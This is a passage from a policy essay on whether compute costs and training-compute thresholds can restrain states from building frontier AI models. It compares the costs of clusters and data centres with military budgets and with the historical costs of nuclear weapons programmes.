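Lawmakers had little choice about most of these military exclusions. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and an American state generally cannot regulate the federal government. California's law does not apply to the Chinese or American military, whether or not they can easily afford the compute to train a large model. That makes it hard to count a military's ability to pay as a failure of cost barriers.

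Even if the laws did cover governments, the penalties would do little to deter a buyer who ignores price. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation. New York's limit is $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. SB 1047 would have applied only to models that cost more than $100 million, and a $1 million fine would add less than 1% to that cost. Large companies have other reasons to comply, such as their reputation and the risk of lawsuits, but a secret military programme has fewer.

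Regulators may find it easier to reach governments through the companies they buy from. Armies without the staff to train a frontier model buy or adapt commercial ones, and the developers of those models must write safety frameworks and report incidents whoever their customers are. This gives regulators some information about the models armies can obtain commercially, but none about the models armies build themselves.

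### Runs that outsiders can see

Large training runs are visible, which makes compute easier to regulate, and this advantage partly remains when the target is a state instead of a company. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, agrees with earlier writers that nobody can hide a frontier-scale data centre. Observers can track it through satellite images and power grid records.

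But a state can withhold the grid records and keep visitors out. Satellites would still show a large building with a lot of cooling equipment, but not what the computers inside were doing. Belfield's plan for companies addresses this through reports on how data centres use their chips, which would eventually lead to inspections. A government can order a company to let inspectors in, but nobody can order a foreign defence ministry to do so, and whether rivals would agree to inspect one another depends little on price.

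If outsiders do detect a training run, the detection is only as useful as their response. A regulator that finds an unreported run at a company can fine the company or order it to stop. A foreign government that finds one at a military base has to choose among protest, sanctions, sabotage, and a run of its own.

Rahman also finds that concealing a run of about 10²⁵ FLOP would cost roughly three times as much as doing it openly, and that the penalty rises for larger runs. The extra cost would be a serious obstacle for a start-up but would not deter a rich state.

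### Danger that keeps pace with cost

Newsom's objection that small models may also be dangerous has some support in the rules. The American order of 2023 had a second, lower threshold for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Rahman gives it as 10²³ FLOP, a thousandth of the general threshold. The order's drafters evidently thought that a cheap model trained on such data could be dangerous. When the California Legislature passed SB 53, it similarly conceded in the bill's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose a significant catastrophic risk, and that further laws may then be necessary.

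Armies have particular reasons to want specialised models, such as systems that pick out vehicles in satellite images or guide a drone when its radio link fails. These systems don't need the range of abilities of a general-purpose model, and they probably need far less compute. A threshold of 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ FLOP would not cover them even if the law applied to armies, and a poor state could afford them as well as a rich one.

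The laws also leave out inference, the computing a developer does each time somebody uses a trained model. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, compared the EU's Act, the American order and Britain's emerging rules for frontier models, and found that they all set their thresholds by training compute and attach no duty to inference. California and New York also count later fine-tuning, which is further training that adjusts a finished model, but not inference.

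A developer can make up for less training with more inference, for instance by having the model reason for longer or try a problem many times. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that if a model uses 100 to 1,000 times more compute per answer than would normally be efficient, its developer can usually cut training compute by a factor of about 100. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train might then match one that took 10²⁶. For mathematics and coding, they think using 100,000 to a million times more compute per answer can cut training compute by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. These figures are rough because they come from experiments designed for other purposes.

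Using less compute for training and more for each answer is a bad trade for a company with millions of customers, because the extra cost recurs with every answer. It may suit an intelligence agency that has a few hundred hard questions and doesn't much care what each answer costs. The gap in training thresholds is therefore most useful to buyers who ignore price, since they can stay below a threshold and make up for the lost ability by spending more on each answer.

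Regulating use directly would not obviously help. Ansari rated twenty ways of monitoring, verifying or restricting what people do with a model once it is running. Fifteen rely on technology that big AI providers already use in production. Ansari rated none adequate against a capable state that runs the model itself, presumably because such a state controls the computers the safeguards would have to run on.

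Defenders of thresholds can accept nearly all of this. Casper and colleagues want thresholds to trigger registration, and a threshold that catches most of the important civilian models is worth having even if it misses some military ones. Ansari also considers training thresholds useful as a first screen.

### Proposals that have to keep others out

The gaps are harder to excuse when the purpose is to stop anybody from building certain models. The strictest proposal is an international agreement that Scher and colleagues drafted in 2025. According to Rahman's summary, it would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP and fine-tuning above 10²³. Authorities would allow but monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Owners would have to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Nvidia sold the H100 before the H200, which has about the same raw speed, and researchers often use the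 H100 as a unit for measuring other chips.

These limits are very low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by Belfield's figures, twenty times the proposed ban. If renting the compute for a run of 10²⁶ FLOP costs $100 million, a run of 10²⁴ costs about $1 million. Many companies and universities could afford that, and so could any government. The price of compute therefore does almost nothing to help the treaty, which has to work through law, registration and monitoring. The limit on clusters is meant to extend the monitoring to nearly everyone, since a cluster of 16 H100s would need about two years at full speed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP.

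How well such a ban would hold against a state depends on whether the state has joined and whether it complies. A member that keeps its word is bound by the agreement, whatever its budget. A government that never joined would face no legal limit, and a run at this scale would cost it very little. A member that cheats has to pay for secrecy, but that expense is too small to deter a rich state. The treaty therefore needs a good chance of detecting violations and a response that a cheating government would fear.

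Belfield's plan takes a different approach and depends more on the high cost of training. It has four parts: national rules with compute thresholds, an international agency to check them, an agreement about chips, and a joint frontier training project run by the United States and its allies. The first two parts assume that only a few very rich organisations can train frontier models. Belfield acknowledges this and names several developments that would make the plan much less attractive, including big improvements in algorithms and an end to the gains from larger runs.

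That list omits governments that will pay any price, probably because the plan already allows for them. Belfield includes the richest states, along with the richest companies, among those that can still afford training. The paper also presents the joint project as an alternative to "national megaprojects", in which individual governments would build frontier AI on their own, so it assumes that some states will pay. High costs keep out universities, start-ups and most criminals, but the plan needs the agreement about chips to deal with governments.

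That agreement would deny the most advanced chips to any country whose national rules the international agency had not certified, however much the country offered to pay. Belfield thinks suppliers could enforce it because there are so few of them. Many steps in making AI chips have only one to three companies, whereas each of the dual-use goods (those with both civilian and military uses) that nuclear suppliers control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers.

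The promise of chips is also meant to persuade governments to join. That offer is strong for a country that cannot get chips any other way, but weaker for a state that can buy smuggled ones at several times the price or expects to make its own within a few years. Those are roughly the states the plan most needs to bring in. The objection that cost barriers fail against governments applies to Belfield's reasons for expecting few developers, but it applies to the chip agreement only if governments can use money to get enough chips for a frontier run outside the agreement.

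## Can a state afford frontier computing power?

Belfield expected rising costs to leave frontier training to the richest companies and states. How rich a state has to be depends on what it needs to buy. It can pay for a few months' use of chips if someone will rent them to it, but otherwise it has to buy a whole cluster and put up a building for it. Either way, it may also have to pay for the research that precedes the final training run.

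### The final run and the experiments before it

Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on the AI industry, estimated in 2024 that the cost of the most expensive final training runs had been growing about 2.4-fold a year and that, if this continued, the largest would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. These estimates count electricity and the share of the hardware's useful life that a run uses up. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* charts the institute's figures up to July 2026, when the record was in the hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times the cost of GPT-4. Developers disclose little about their largest models, so the true record may be higher.

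Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert compute into money like this:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP per second × share of peak achieved × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

This estimate is for a developer that rents H800s, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for China, at $1.50 to $3.00 an hour and gets 15% to 35% of the chips' peak speed in the main phase of training. In the middle of both ranges, a run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 112 million chip-hours and costs about $250 million. The cost falls to about $120 million at the lowest price and highest speed, and rises to about $560 million at the highest price and lowest speed.

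The experiments usually cost much more than the final training run. According to Denain and Wu, OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024, but only about $500 million of that went to the final runs of models it released. The rest paid for trying out ideas, generating training data and training models it didn't release. Final runs were also a small share of spending at two much smaller Chinese companies. MiniMax spent 23% of its $141 million on them, and Z.ai spent 12% of its $216 million. At OpenAI's ratio, a state that did all its own research would need $5 billion for a model whose final run cost $500 million.

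A state that copies others might need less computing power, since companies behind the frontier can learn from publications, rumours and the leaders' models. MiniMax, which devoted the largest share to final runs, had extracted over 13 million exchanges from Anthropic's Claude models, according to Anthropic. But Z.ai's share was close to OpenAI's, and three companies are too few to support a firm conclusion.

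Frontier spending has since risen well above the 2024 figures. Anthropic's stock-market filing lists $8.9 billion in compute and infrastructure expense for the first half of 2026, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the expense at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter alone, growing fourfold a year, compared with threefold at OpenAI. The company has committed to at least $542 billion of future spending on compute and infrastructure, partly under contracts of up to 20 years, according to Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026).

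An army would not need to spend that much, because much of the money goes to serving customers. According to Epoch AI's breakdown, Anthropic spent about $4.1 billion on compute for developing models in 2025 and $2.7 billion on compute for running them.

### The cluster

A data centre with one gigawatt of computing equipment costs about $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. One gigawatt is rather more than San Diego's average power draw, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). Epoch AI puts the total cost, spread over the life of the equipment, at $8.5 billion a year. If the computers lasted only three years, it would be $13 billion a year.

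The cost of a leading site is growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that a Memphis data centre owned by Elon Musk's SpaceXAI had cost $9.1 billion by October 2025 and $35.8 billion by June 2026, and projects a total of $58 billion by early 2027. In June 2026 the site held the equivalent of 1.1 million H100s, at about $32,000 per H100-equivalent. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the largest site has doubled every seven months since August 2024.

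A state that wants one model does not need a gigawatt site, which companies split among many jobs and users. On Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, 100,000 H100s would finish a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in a little under seven weeks. At the Colossus 2 price per unit, that cluster would cost about $3.2 billion, less than a tenth of the price of the gigawatt site.

### Three times and five times the price

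The percentages below compare the full purchase price with one year of military spending, using the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's estimates for 2024. Most of these budgets have risen since, but not enough to matter here. North Korea publishes no usable figure. South Korea's central bank puts the North's whole economy at roughly $30 billion a year, and the US State Department has estimated that about a quarter goes to the armed forces, so $7.5 billion is a fair guess. Britain represents the middle powers.

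| State | Military spending | 100,000 H100s, normal price | At 3× | At 5× | Gigawatt site, normal price | At 3× | At 5× |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | $997 billion | 0.3% | 1% | 2% | 4% | 11% | 19% |
| China | $314 billion | 1% | 3% | 5% | 12% | 36% | 61% |
| Russia | $149 billion | 2% | 6% | 11% | 26% | 77% | 128% |
| Britain | $82 billion | 4% | 12% | 20% | 46% | 139% | 232% |
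| North Korea | about $7.5 billion | 43% | 128% | 213% | 507% | 1,520% | 2,533% |

Paying five times the normal price would hardly matter to the United States. China could buy a single-model cluster at that price without much trouble. A gigawatt site would take three fifths of its annual military spending, which would be painful but possible if spread over three or four years. The higher price makes the most difference to Russia and Britain. Either could still afford a single-model cluster, but the gigawatt site would go from a very large project to one that no defence ministry could fund in peacetime. North Korea would struggle even at the normal price, though it has built nuclear weapons with the same small economy.

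The gigawatt site costs about as much as three aircraft carriers like the American *Gerald R. Ford*, which cost about $13 billion. Britain's two newest carriers together cost about $8 billion, a little less than 100,000 H100s would cost at triple the price. Russia's armament programme for 2018 to 2027 provided for some 20 trillion roubles, around $35 billion a year at the exchange rate of the time, so the gigawatt site would cost about as much as a full year of the programme. The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses in Seoul estimated that North Korea spent $400 million to $650 million on the 33 missiles it fired in the first half of 2022. The smaller cluster would cost at least five times that. China publishes no comparable figures for its weapons.

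The table multiplies the whole purchase price, including the building. The effect is smaller if only the servers cost more, as happens when a buyer has to use smugglers. Servers make up 60% of the yearly cost of a gigawatt site, so tripling their price multiplies that cost by 2.2, and quintupling their price multiplies it by 3.4.

Cost multiples of this size do occur. The unofficial price of H200 servers tripled for Chinese buyers, and a state that relies on its own chips may pay a similar premium. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* puts the cost of Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, at $6.4 billion for the equivalent of 81,000 H100s. That is about $79,000 per H100 equivalent, 2.5 times the figure for Colossus 2.

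A state can also borrow to buy computing power instead of taking the money from its defence budget. When Anthropic announced a $50 billion investment in American computing infrastructure in November 2025, its annualised revenue was under $9 billion. Epoch AI has identified nearly $50 billion of debt connected with the project. Britain's government collects more than £1 trillion a year and could borrow far more than $50 billion. Russia has less room to borrow because it is paying for a war and has little access to foreign lenders.

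Keeping up with the frontier is harder than reaching it once. Military budgets normally grow by a few per cent a year, while the largest sites have been more than tripling. Epoch AI projects that Meta's Hyperion site will hold the equivalent of 3.7 million H100s at the start of 2028. At today's cost per unit, that is about $119 billion, or 38% of China's military spending in 2024 and 80% of Russia's. At triple the price, it would exceed China's military budget. So if the trend holds and China wants to match the largest American sites, a price multiple it can absorb in 2026 could become a real obstacle within two years. Costs fall over time for a state that settles for models from a few years earlier.

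### The price of a weaker chip

A government can also raise a rival's costs by limiting it to worse chips. In 2025 Nvidia was preparing the B30A for China, a chip with half the processing speed and memory bandwidth of its leading B300, reportedly for about half the price. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, calculated in *Should the US Sell Blackwell Chips to China?* (2025) what a Chinese company would pay for a B30A cluster that matched a B300 cluster.

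The company would need twice as many servers, at about 55% of the price each, so its servers would cost 1.1 times as much. It would also need about twice the networking equipment. Electricity would cost only 0.8 times as much, because a B30A server would draw less than half the power. IFP then weighted these by their usual shares of a frontier cluster's cost, which are 71% for servers, 19% for networking and 10% for energy:

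0.71 × 1.1 + 0.19 × 2 + 0.10 × 0.8 = 1.24

The report's summary rounds this to about 20% and adds that state subsidies could easily cover the gap. For China that is surely right. Even if the full 24% applied to a $38 billion site, it would add about $9 billion, or 3% of China's military spending for one year. IFP was arguing against the sale and had to rely on leaked specifications and reported prices, but its estimate would have to be several times too low to change the conclusion. Halving the power of each chip does little to stop a buyer who can order twice as many. When Washington allowed the H200 instead, its rule capped total shipments.

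### Paying less than the market price

Governments also have powers that ordinary customers lack. The US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept certain government orders and fill them before others. Federal rules forbid suppliers to charge more for these orders than for comparable ordinary ones. The Pentagon gives this priority to roughly 300,000 orders a year, mostly for routine military supplies. In a shortage, the US military could therefore get its chips at the list price while other buyers bid for the rest.

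Governments can also threaten a company directly. In February 2026, the Pentagon threatened to use the Act against Anthropic, which had refused to drop its limits on military use of its models. The Pentagon eventually declared the company a supply chain risk instead. The dispute was over models, but the Act also covers goods such as chips.

The Dutch government went further with the chipmaker Nexperia, a Dutch company with a Chinese owner. In the autumn of 2025, it used a 1952 law to give a minister the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. The order cost the state almost no money, but China then stopped exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and car makers began to run short of parts. The minister suspended the order in November.

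Russia and China have broader powers on paper. A Russian law of July 2022 bars companies from refusing state defence contracts, and China's defence mobilisation law of 2010 lets the state requisition civilian property and compensate the owners afterwards.

These powers are most useful to states with big computing companies at home. According to ITPro's *$200 billion to build a data center?*, companies own 80% of large AI machines, up from 40% in 2019. Epoch AI estimates that Alibaba's data centre at Zhangbei, in northern China, reached the equivalent of about 130,000 H100s in January 2026. On Denain and Wu's middle assumptions, the Chinese army could do a run of about 2.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP if it took over the data centre for three months. Alibaba and its customers would bear most of the cost unless the state compensated them. North Korea has no such company to requisition from, and Russia has none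 with nearly as many chips.

Other governments are paying part of the cost of data centres and leaving companies to find the rest. The US Department of Energy announced in October 2025 that it would work with Nvidia and Oracle to build Solstice, a machine with 100,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. The EU plans five sites with at least 100,000 H100-equivalents each. A €20 billion fund would cover about a third of the capital cost, according to interface, a European think tank. In the United Arab Emirates, G42, whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, owns a site meant for OpenAI. Epoch AI projects that the site will hold the equivalent of two million H100s by 2028, far more than the Emirates could easily justify as a purely military purchase.

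On money alone, the United States and China can afford frontier computing power at any price multiple considered here, at least for now. Russia and Britain can afford enough for one model but would have trouble keeping up, and North Korea probably can't afford even one. A government that can pay may still choose not to. Congress approved only $30 million in 2026 for the National AI Research Resource, which gives American researchers access to compute, according to CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026). The chips may also be unavailable. CNAS reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese maker of most of the world's advanced chips, turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more manufacturing capacity.

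## How much have states paid for nuclear weapons?

Several governments treated money as secondary when they pursued nuclear weapons, which partly supports the view that a state that wants the bomb badly enough will pay whatever it costs, even if its people go hungry. People who doubt that cost can stop a government usually have cases like North Korea in mind. It has tested six nuclear devices, though it could hardly afford the chips for a single frontier model. But some countries' bombs cost less than is commonly thought, and Iraq and Libya spent freely without getting one.

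### Programmes that produced a bomb

By the end of 1945 the United States had spent $1.9 billion on the Manhattan Project, its wartime programme to build an atomic bomb. Brookings, a Washington think tank, puts that at $21.6 billion in 1996 prices. In today's prices it is between $35 billion and $45 billion, depending on the price index, which is about the cost of a one-gigawatt data centre. The American economy produced around $820 billion of goods and services from 1942 to 1945, so the project took a little over 0.2% of output, a third of what the country spent on tanks.

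Manhattan Project officials showed their disregard for cost mainly by paying for several routes to the bomb at once, because nobody knew which would work first. A buyer with more time would have picked one method and saved much of the money. According to the historian Alex Wellerstein's breakdown on the Nuclear Secrecy Blog, 27% of the spending went to a gaseous diffusion plant for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the type that can sustain a nuclear explosion. Another 25% went to a plant that enriched uranium electromagnetically, and 21% went to the site that made plutonium, the other bomb material. Only about 4% went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, where scientists designed the weapons.

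The Manhattan Project had produced four devices by August 1945, at an average cost of $5 billion each in 1996 prices. The next bomb cost far less, because most of the money had gone into plants that could keep producing.

Stalin was just as willing to spend. Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who led the Soviet programme, noted after a meeting in January 1946 that Stalin saw no need to look for cheaper ways of doing the work. The number of workers is a better guide to the programme's size than a dollar total, because the Soviet state set its own prices and used prisoners for much of the mining and construction. The CIA estimated in 1950 that 330,000 to 460,000 people worked on the programme, many of them in uranium mines in Eastern Europe. Even the higher number is equal to only about half a per cent of the Soviet workforce. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, two years after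 a famine.

Pakistan has never published what its bomb cost. Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, who launched the programme in 1972, had said years earlier that Pakistanis would eat grass if necessary to get one. The equipment alone probably didn't require such sacrifice, because Pakistan enriched its uranium with gas centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that use far less electricity than the American wartime plants did. The Carnegie Endowment (2005) dates Pakistan's first bomb's worth of enriched uranium to the mid-1980s. The larger cost was the aid, worth more than $500 million a year, that the United States cut off in 1990 because of the programme. That was more than 1% of Pakistan's annual output, then about $40 billion, but Pakistan continued the programme.

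A South Korean government analysis put North Korea's total spending on nuclear weapons at $1.1 billion to $3.2 billion, according to The Japan Times (2016). The Korea Institute for Defense Analyses estimates $1.1 billion to $1.6 billion over fifty years. The Citizen's *North Korea spends billions on developing nukes as people starve* reports the institute's breakdown, which includes $600 million to $700 million for reactors and fuel plants and $200 million to $400 million for uranium enrichment. A cluster of 100,000 H100s would cost about $3.2 billion, twice the institute's upper figure.

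The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons (ICAN) gives much higher figures. It estimated that North Korea spent $620 million in 2019 alone, and CTV News (2022) reports a figure of up to $642 million for 2021. At that rate, North Korea would spend the institute's fifty-year total in under three years. But ICAN multiplied two other estimates rather than adding up purchases. Asia Business Daily's *North Korea Estimated to Spend $620 Million on Nuclear Development Last Year* explains that one put defence at about 35% of national income and the other put nuclear weapons at 6% of the defence budget. Together these give about 2% of income a year, and an error in either would affect the result.

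Estimates that add up the cost of facilities can be too low, because North Korea pays its workers almost nothing. The country may give up much more than it spends if the same engineers and cement could have gone into farming. If ICAN's estimate is roughly right, North Korea devotes as large a share of its income to nuclear weapons alone as many NATO members spend on their entire armed forces. Curtis Melvin, a researcher at Johns Hopkins University, told VOA in 2017 that this was "probably a cost the country can absorb".

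### Iraq's ten years

Iraq probably spent more than North Korea but never built a bomb. In *Iraq's Secret Nuclear Weapons Program*, Davis and Kay (1992) valued the equipment and staff that Iraq deployed between 1981 and 1991 at perhaps $5 billion to $10 billion, or $12 billion to $24 billion today. Davis and Kay had both taken part in the UN inspections after the 1991 Gulf War, and they estimated that the programme employed 7,000 scientists and 20,000 workers. Iraq's economy produced about $40 billion in 1989, so the programme would have absorbed 1% to 2.5% of output each year.

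In *Botching the Bomb*, the political scientist Hymans (2012) gives a much lower figure of $1 billion over the ten years. He may be counting only direct spending, while Davis and Kay put a value on everything they found. NTI, a Washington nuclear security organisation, also gives $5 billion to $10 billion. *Iraq's shop-till-you-drop nuclear program* describes billions of dollars going into several technical routes at once, as in the Manhattan Project, with extensive foreign help. The higher range looks more plausible for a programme with 27,000 staff, though nobody has published full accounts.

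Much of Iraq's money seems to have gone into electromagnetic enrichment, the method used in the wartime plant that cost the Americans $478 million. Very large magnets bend a beam of charged uranium atoms so that the lighter ones land apart from the heavier ones. The United States mostly abandoned the method soon after the war because gaseous diffusion was cheaper. Iraq revived it partly because the method depended less on imports that other countries controlled. Iraq said in 1991 that eight separators worked and technicians were setting up another seventeen.

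Export controls therefore made enriched uranium more expensive for Iraq by pushing it towards a wasteful method. Iraq could afford this because it had oil, and it is not clear that the extra cost would have stopped it. Davis and Kay judged that the electromagnetic plant had put Iraq 18 to 30 months away from having enough material for a bomb. The programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, after which UN inspectors dismantled it.

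### Prices on the illicit market

The most important private seller of nuclear technology was A. Q. Khan, the metallurgist behind Pakistan's enrichment plant. By the mid-1980s Pakistan was moving to a better centrifuge, which left Khan with surplus parts for the older model, according to the Carnegie Endowment. Because the parts were surplus, their price presumably depended more on how badly a customer wanted them than on what they had cost to make.

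Libya paid Khan's network at least $100 million, according to American officials quoted in Arab News' *Libya Paid Qadeer $100m in Nuke Deal* (2004). The deal covered almost everything a weapons programme would need, including training. The Los Angeles Times' *New Branch Found in Nuclear Network* reports that the same sum was paid over ten years. That is about $190 million in today's money, or about 0.3% of Libya's output in one year. Libya received twenty complete centrifuges of the older type, parts for 200 more, and two of a newer type. It never had a working plant. Hymans writes that when inspectors arrived after Libya gave up the project in 2003, they found much of the merchandise still in its packing crates.

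Iran paid Khan $3 million for used centrifuge parts, according to a Malaysian police report described in UPI's *Pakistan's nuke chief gave Libya uranium* (2004). According to an account attributed to Khan, which Fox News published, Iranians gave an intermediary $5 million for technical drawings. The payments may overlap. Neither can be used to calculate a price premium, because such goods had no lawful price.

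The Duelfer report, published by the Iraq Survey Group in 2004, gives figures for some of Iraq's purchases under the UN sanctions of 1990 to 2003, though these were mostly conventional arms and missile parts. The group was the American-led team that searched Iraq for banned weapons after the 2003 invasion. A bank in Belarus charged 15% of the contract price to finance deals between Belarus and Iraq, and a Syrian transport company took another 10% on some of them. Belarusian sellers received nearly $114 million in all. Together, the two fees added a quarter to the price, not counting anything the seller added for the risk.

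The evidence for higher figures is poor. *Procurement* (2003), on the military news site StrategyPage, reports that Iraq paid up to three times the standard price for embargoed equipment. A US Department of Defense review (2003) found that suspect contracts in the UN's Oil-for-Food programme, which let Iraq sell oil to buy civilian supplies, were overpriced by more than 22% on average. Much of that was probably kickbacks to Iraqi officials, so the figure does not measure how sanctions affected prices. American intelligence agencies once reported that Iraq was paying a premium for 60,000 aluminium tubes, which they took as a sign that the tubes were for centrifuges. But Levi's *Technical Difficulties* (2004) points out that an American manufacturer had quoted a higher price for the same tubes than Iraq had negotiated.

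Iraq often got disappointing results for its money. It paid about $1.3 million for 96 used missile engines, around $13,000 each, agreeing to the full price although many arrived damaged. The Iraq Survey Group found no evidence that Iraq ever fitted them to active missiles. Iraq also signed contracts for a Russian-designed air defence system and trained people to use it, but nobody found a way to deliver it secretly. North Korean suppliers signed deals worth $10 million, completed a fraction of the work and then withdrew from some of the agreements. A Taiwanese broker asked more than its rivals for several hundred tank engines, and the Survey Group found no sign that they reached Iraq.

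According to the Iraq Survey Group, the number of countries and companies that helped Iraq evade sanctions rose sharply between 1995 and 2003, largely because the trade was profitable. Paying more therefore brought Iraq more offers and some additional goods, but large or conspicuous items remained very hard to get.

| Programme | Reported cost | Cost in 2026 money | Burden | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
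| United States, 1942–45 | $1.9 billion | $35–45 billion | 0.2% of output a year | Four devices by August 1945 |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 | No reliable figure | – | Up to 0.5% of workers | First test in 1949 |
| Pakistan, from 1972 | Unpublished | – | Over 1% of output a year in lost aid after 1990 | Enough uranium for a bomb by the mid-1980s |
| North Korea, about 50 years | $1.1–3.2 billion | – | 4–11% of one year's output | First test in 2006 |
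| Iraq, 1981–91 | $1–10 billion | $2.4–24 billion | 0.25–2.5% of output a year | No bomb |
| Libya, purchases from the Khan network | At least $100 million | About $190 million | 0.3% of one year's output | No working plant |

ICAN's method gives a heavier burden for North Korea, about 2% of output every year. Even so, none of these states came close to ruining itself to pay for the bomb. The famous examples show that governments will pay a few per cent of national income for a weapon they badly want, but not how much more they would have paid.

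### Governments that gave up

South Korea started a nuclear weapons programme in the early 1970s, after the United States withdrew a division of troops from the country. It tried to buy a plant from France that could extract plutonium from reactor fuel, but cancelled the purchase in early 1976 after the United States warned that it would endanger the alliance and the loans South Korea needed for its nuclear power stations. The plant's price does not seem to have been the obstacle.

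Taiwan began work on nuclear weapons after China's first nuclear test in 1964. The United States, on which Taiwan depended for conventional weapons and reactor fuel, made it stop in the 1970s and again in 1988. Taiwan's economy was growing fast, and it could have afforded a small arsenal by the 1980s.

Cost mattered more in Sweden, which studied building its own bomb for about twenty years before signing the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. Much of the doubt came from within the armed forces. The money would have come from the same defence budget as aircraft and ships, which many officers preferred. Sweden also had reason to expect Western help in a war with the Soviet Union, which made a bomb less necessary.

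Libya had spent little on its nuclear programme for an oil state, and its decision to give the programme up in 2003 was driven more by other pressures than by cost. It wanted an end to American sanctions, which had kept oil companies and investors away, and it had just seen the United States invade Iraq. The programme also did not work, so Libya lost little by giving it up.

More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges, but most of them, including Sweden and Italy, stopped short of a weapon. In MIT News' *3 Questions*, R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who once advised the State Department, says he thinks many states with no pressing threat valued their economic and security ties with the United States and its partners more than they valued a bomb.

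Purchase price was a leading factor in only one of these four decisions. The other three governments weighed the threat of losing an ally, a loan or access to markets. South Korea probably stood to lose many times the price of the plant. Pakistan faced a milder threat in 1990 and carried on, because an enemy next door had the bomb and American aid could not replace a deterrent.

### Money, access or management

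Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that governments can no longer stop a competent state by controlling technology. The central example is the basic gas centrifuge, a 1960s design that nearly any state could now build without foreign help or controlled materials. Kemp draws on the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries and on once-secret American and British government studies. Nextgov's *Expert* (2014) reports that fourteen countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Kemp's explanation is that the technology has not advanced for half a century, while the skills and machine tools of developing countries have improved.

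Costs have fallen greatly as a result. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (2025) quotes Kemp's comparison between the wartime diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, which employed 12,000 people at its peak, and a small centrifuge plant that could enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year. In 2014 the small plant might have cost as little as $20 million. The Oak Ridge plant cost about $9 billion in 2014 prices, about 450 times as much, though it was also far larger. A cost of $20 million would stop almost no government, even if it doubled or tripled.

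Hymans agrees that money is rarely the obstacle, but finds that later weapons projects were slower and succeeded less often. All seven countries that began dedicated projects before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began later, only three had succeeded by 2012, and they took about 17 years. Cheaper and more widely available technology should have produced the opposite trend. Chance alone would rarely produce such a lopsided result.

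Hymans blames management. Building a bomb takes the willing cooperation of many skilled people, and rulers who bully their scientists lose that cooperation. In Iraq, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law Hussein Kamel took over the programme in the mid-1980s. In 1987 he asked the head of the centrifuge team how long the first machine would take. The scientist thought it would take two years but said one out of fear, and Kamel gave him 45 days. The costly rotor cracked on its first test. But China succeeded in the 1960s, soon after a terrible famine. Hibbs (2013), reviewing Hymans's book in *You Can't Always Get What You Want*, credits China's success to high priority, a gifted organiser named Nie Rongzhen, and politicians who left the work alone.

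If Hymans is right, a ruler who wants a weapon more may take longer to get it, because the extra pressure harms the program. That would weaken the common argument that a determined state will always get the weapon if it spends enough.

The Iraqi evidence, however, is disputed. In War on the Rocks' *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb*, the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer agrees that weak institutions crippled both programmes. Libya hired foreign scientists because it had trained too few, and its laboratory equipment, telephones and photocopiers did not work. But she finds that scientists ran the Iraqi programme for most of its existence with little interference from Saddam. The programme made some progress after Kamel reorganised it, helped by equipment from Germany and elsewhere. In her account, Iraq would most likely have had the bomb by the mid-1990s if it had not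 invaded Kuwait, whereas Hymans thinks the programme had already collapsed from within.

Davis and Kay's estimate of 18 to 30 months fits Braut-Hegghammer's version better. But it covers only the uranium, and Iraq would still have had to make a working weapon. North Korea's first test, in 2006, largely failed, and Hymans cites it as a warning against assuming that the last steps are easy.

Export controls could also explain the slowdown in nuclear projects. Hymans calls this the most credible rival to his own explanation, but objects that controls became a serious obstacle only in the 1990s, about twenty years after projects began to slow. That is a good reason to doubt that controls caused the whole slowdown, but a weaker reason to think they had little effect from the 1990s on. Iraq's programme advanced when the country could buy from Europe and never recovered under the sanctions and inspections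 of the 1990s, although the sanctions also cut Iraq's income severely.

Both sides can also cite Iran. Hymans wrote in 2012 that Iran had needed 25 years just to start accumulating uranium enriched to 20%, well below weapons grade, while American and Israeli officials kept postponing their forecasts of an Iranian bomb. By the time Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had enriched uranium to 60% but had not built a weapon. Controls, sabotage, poor management and Iran's own caution could each explain part of the delay, and their effects are very difficult to separate.

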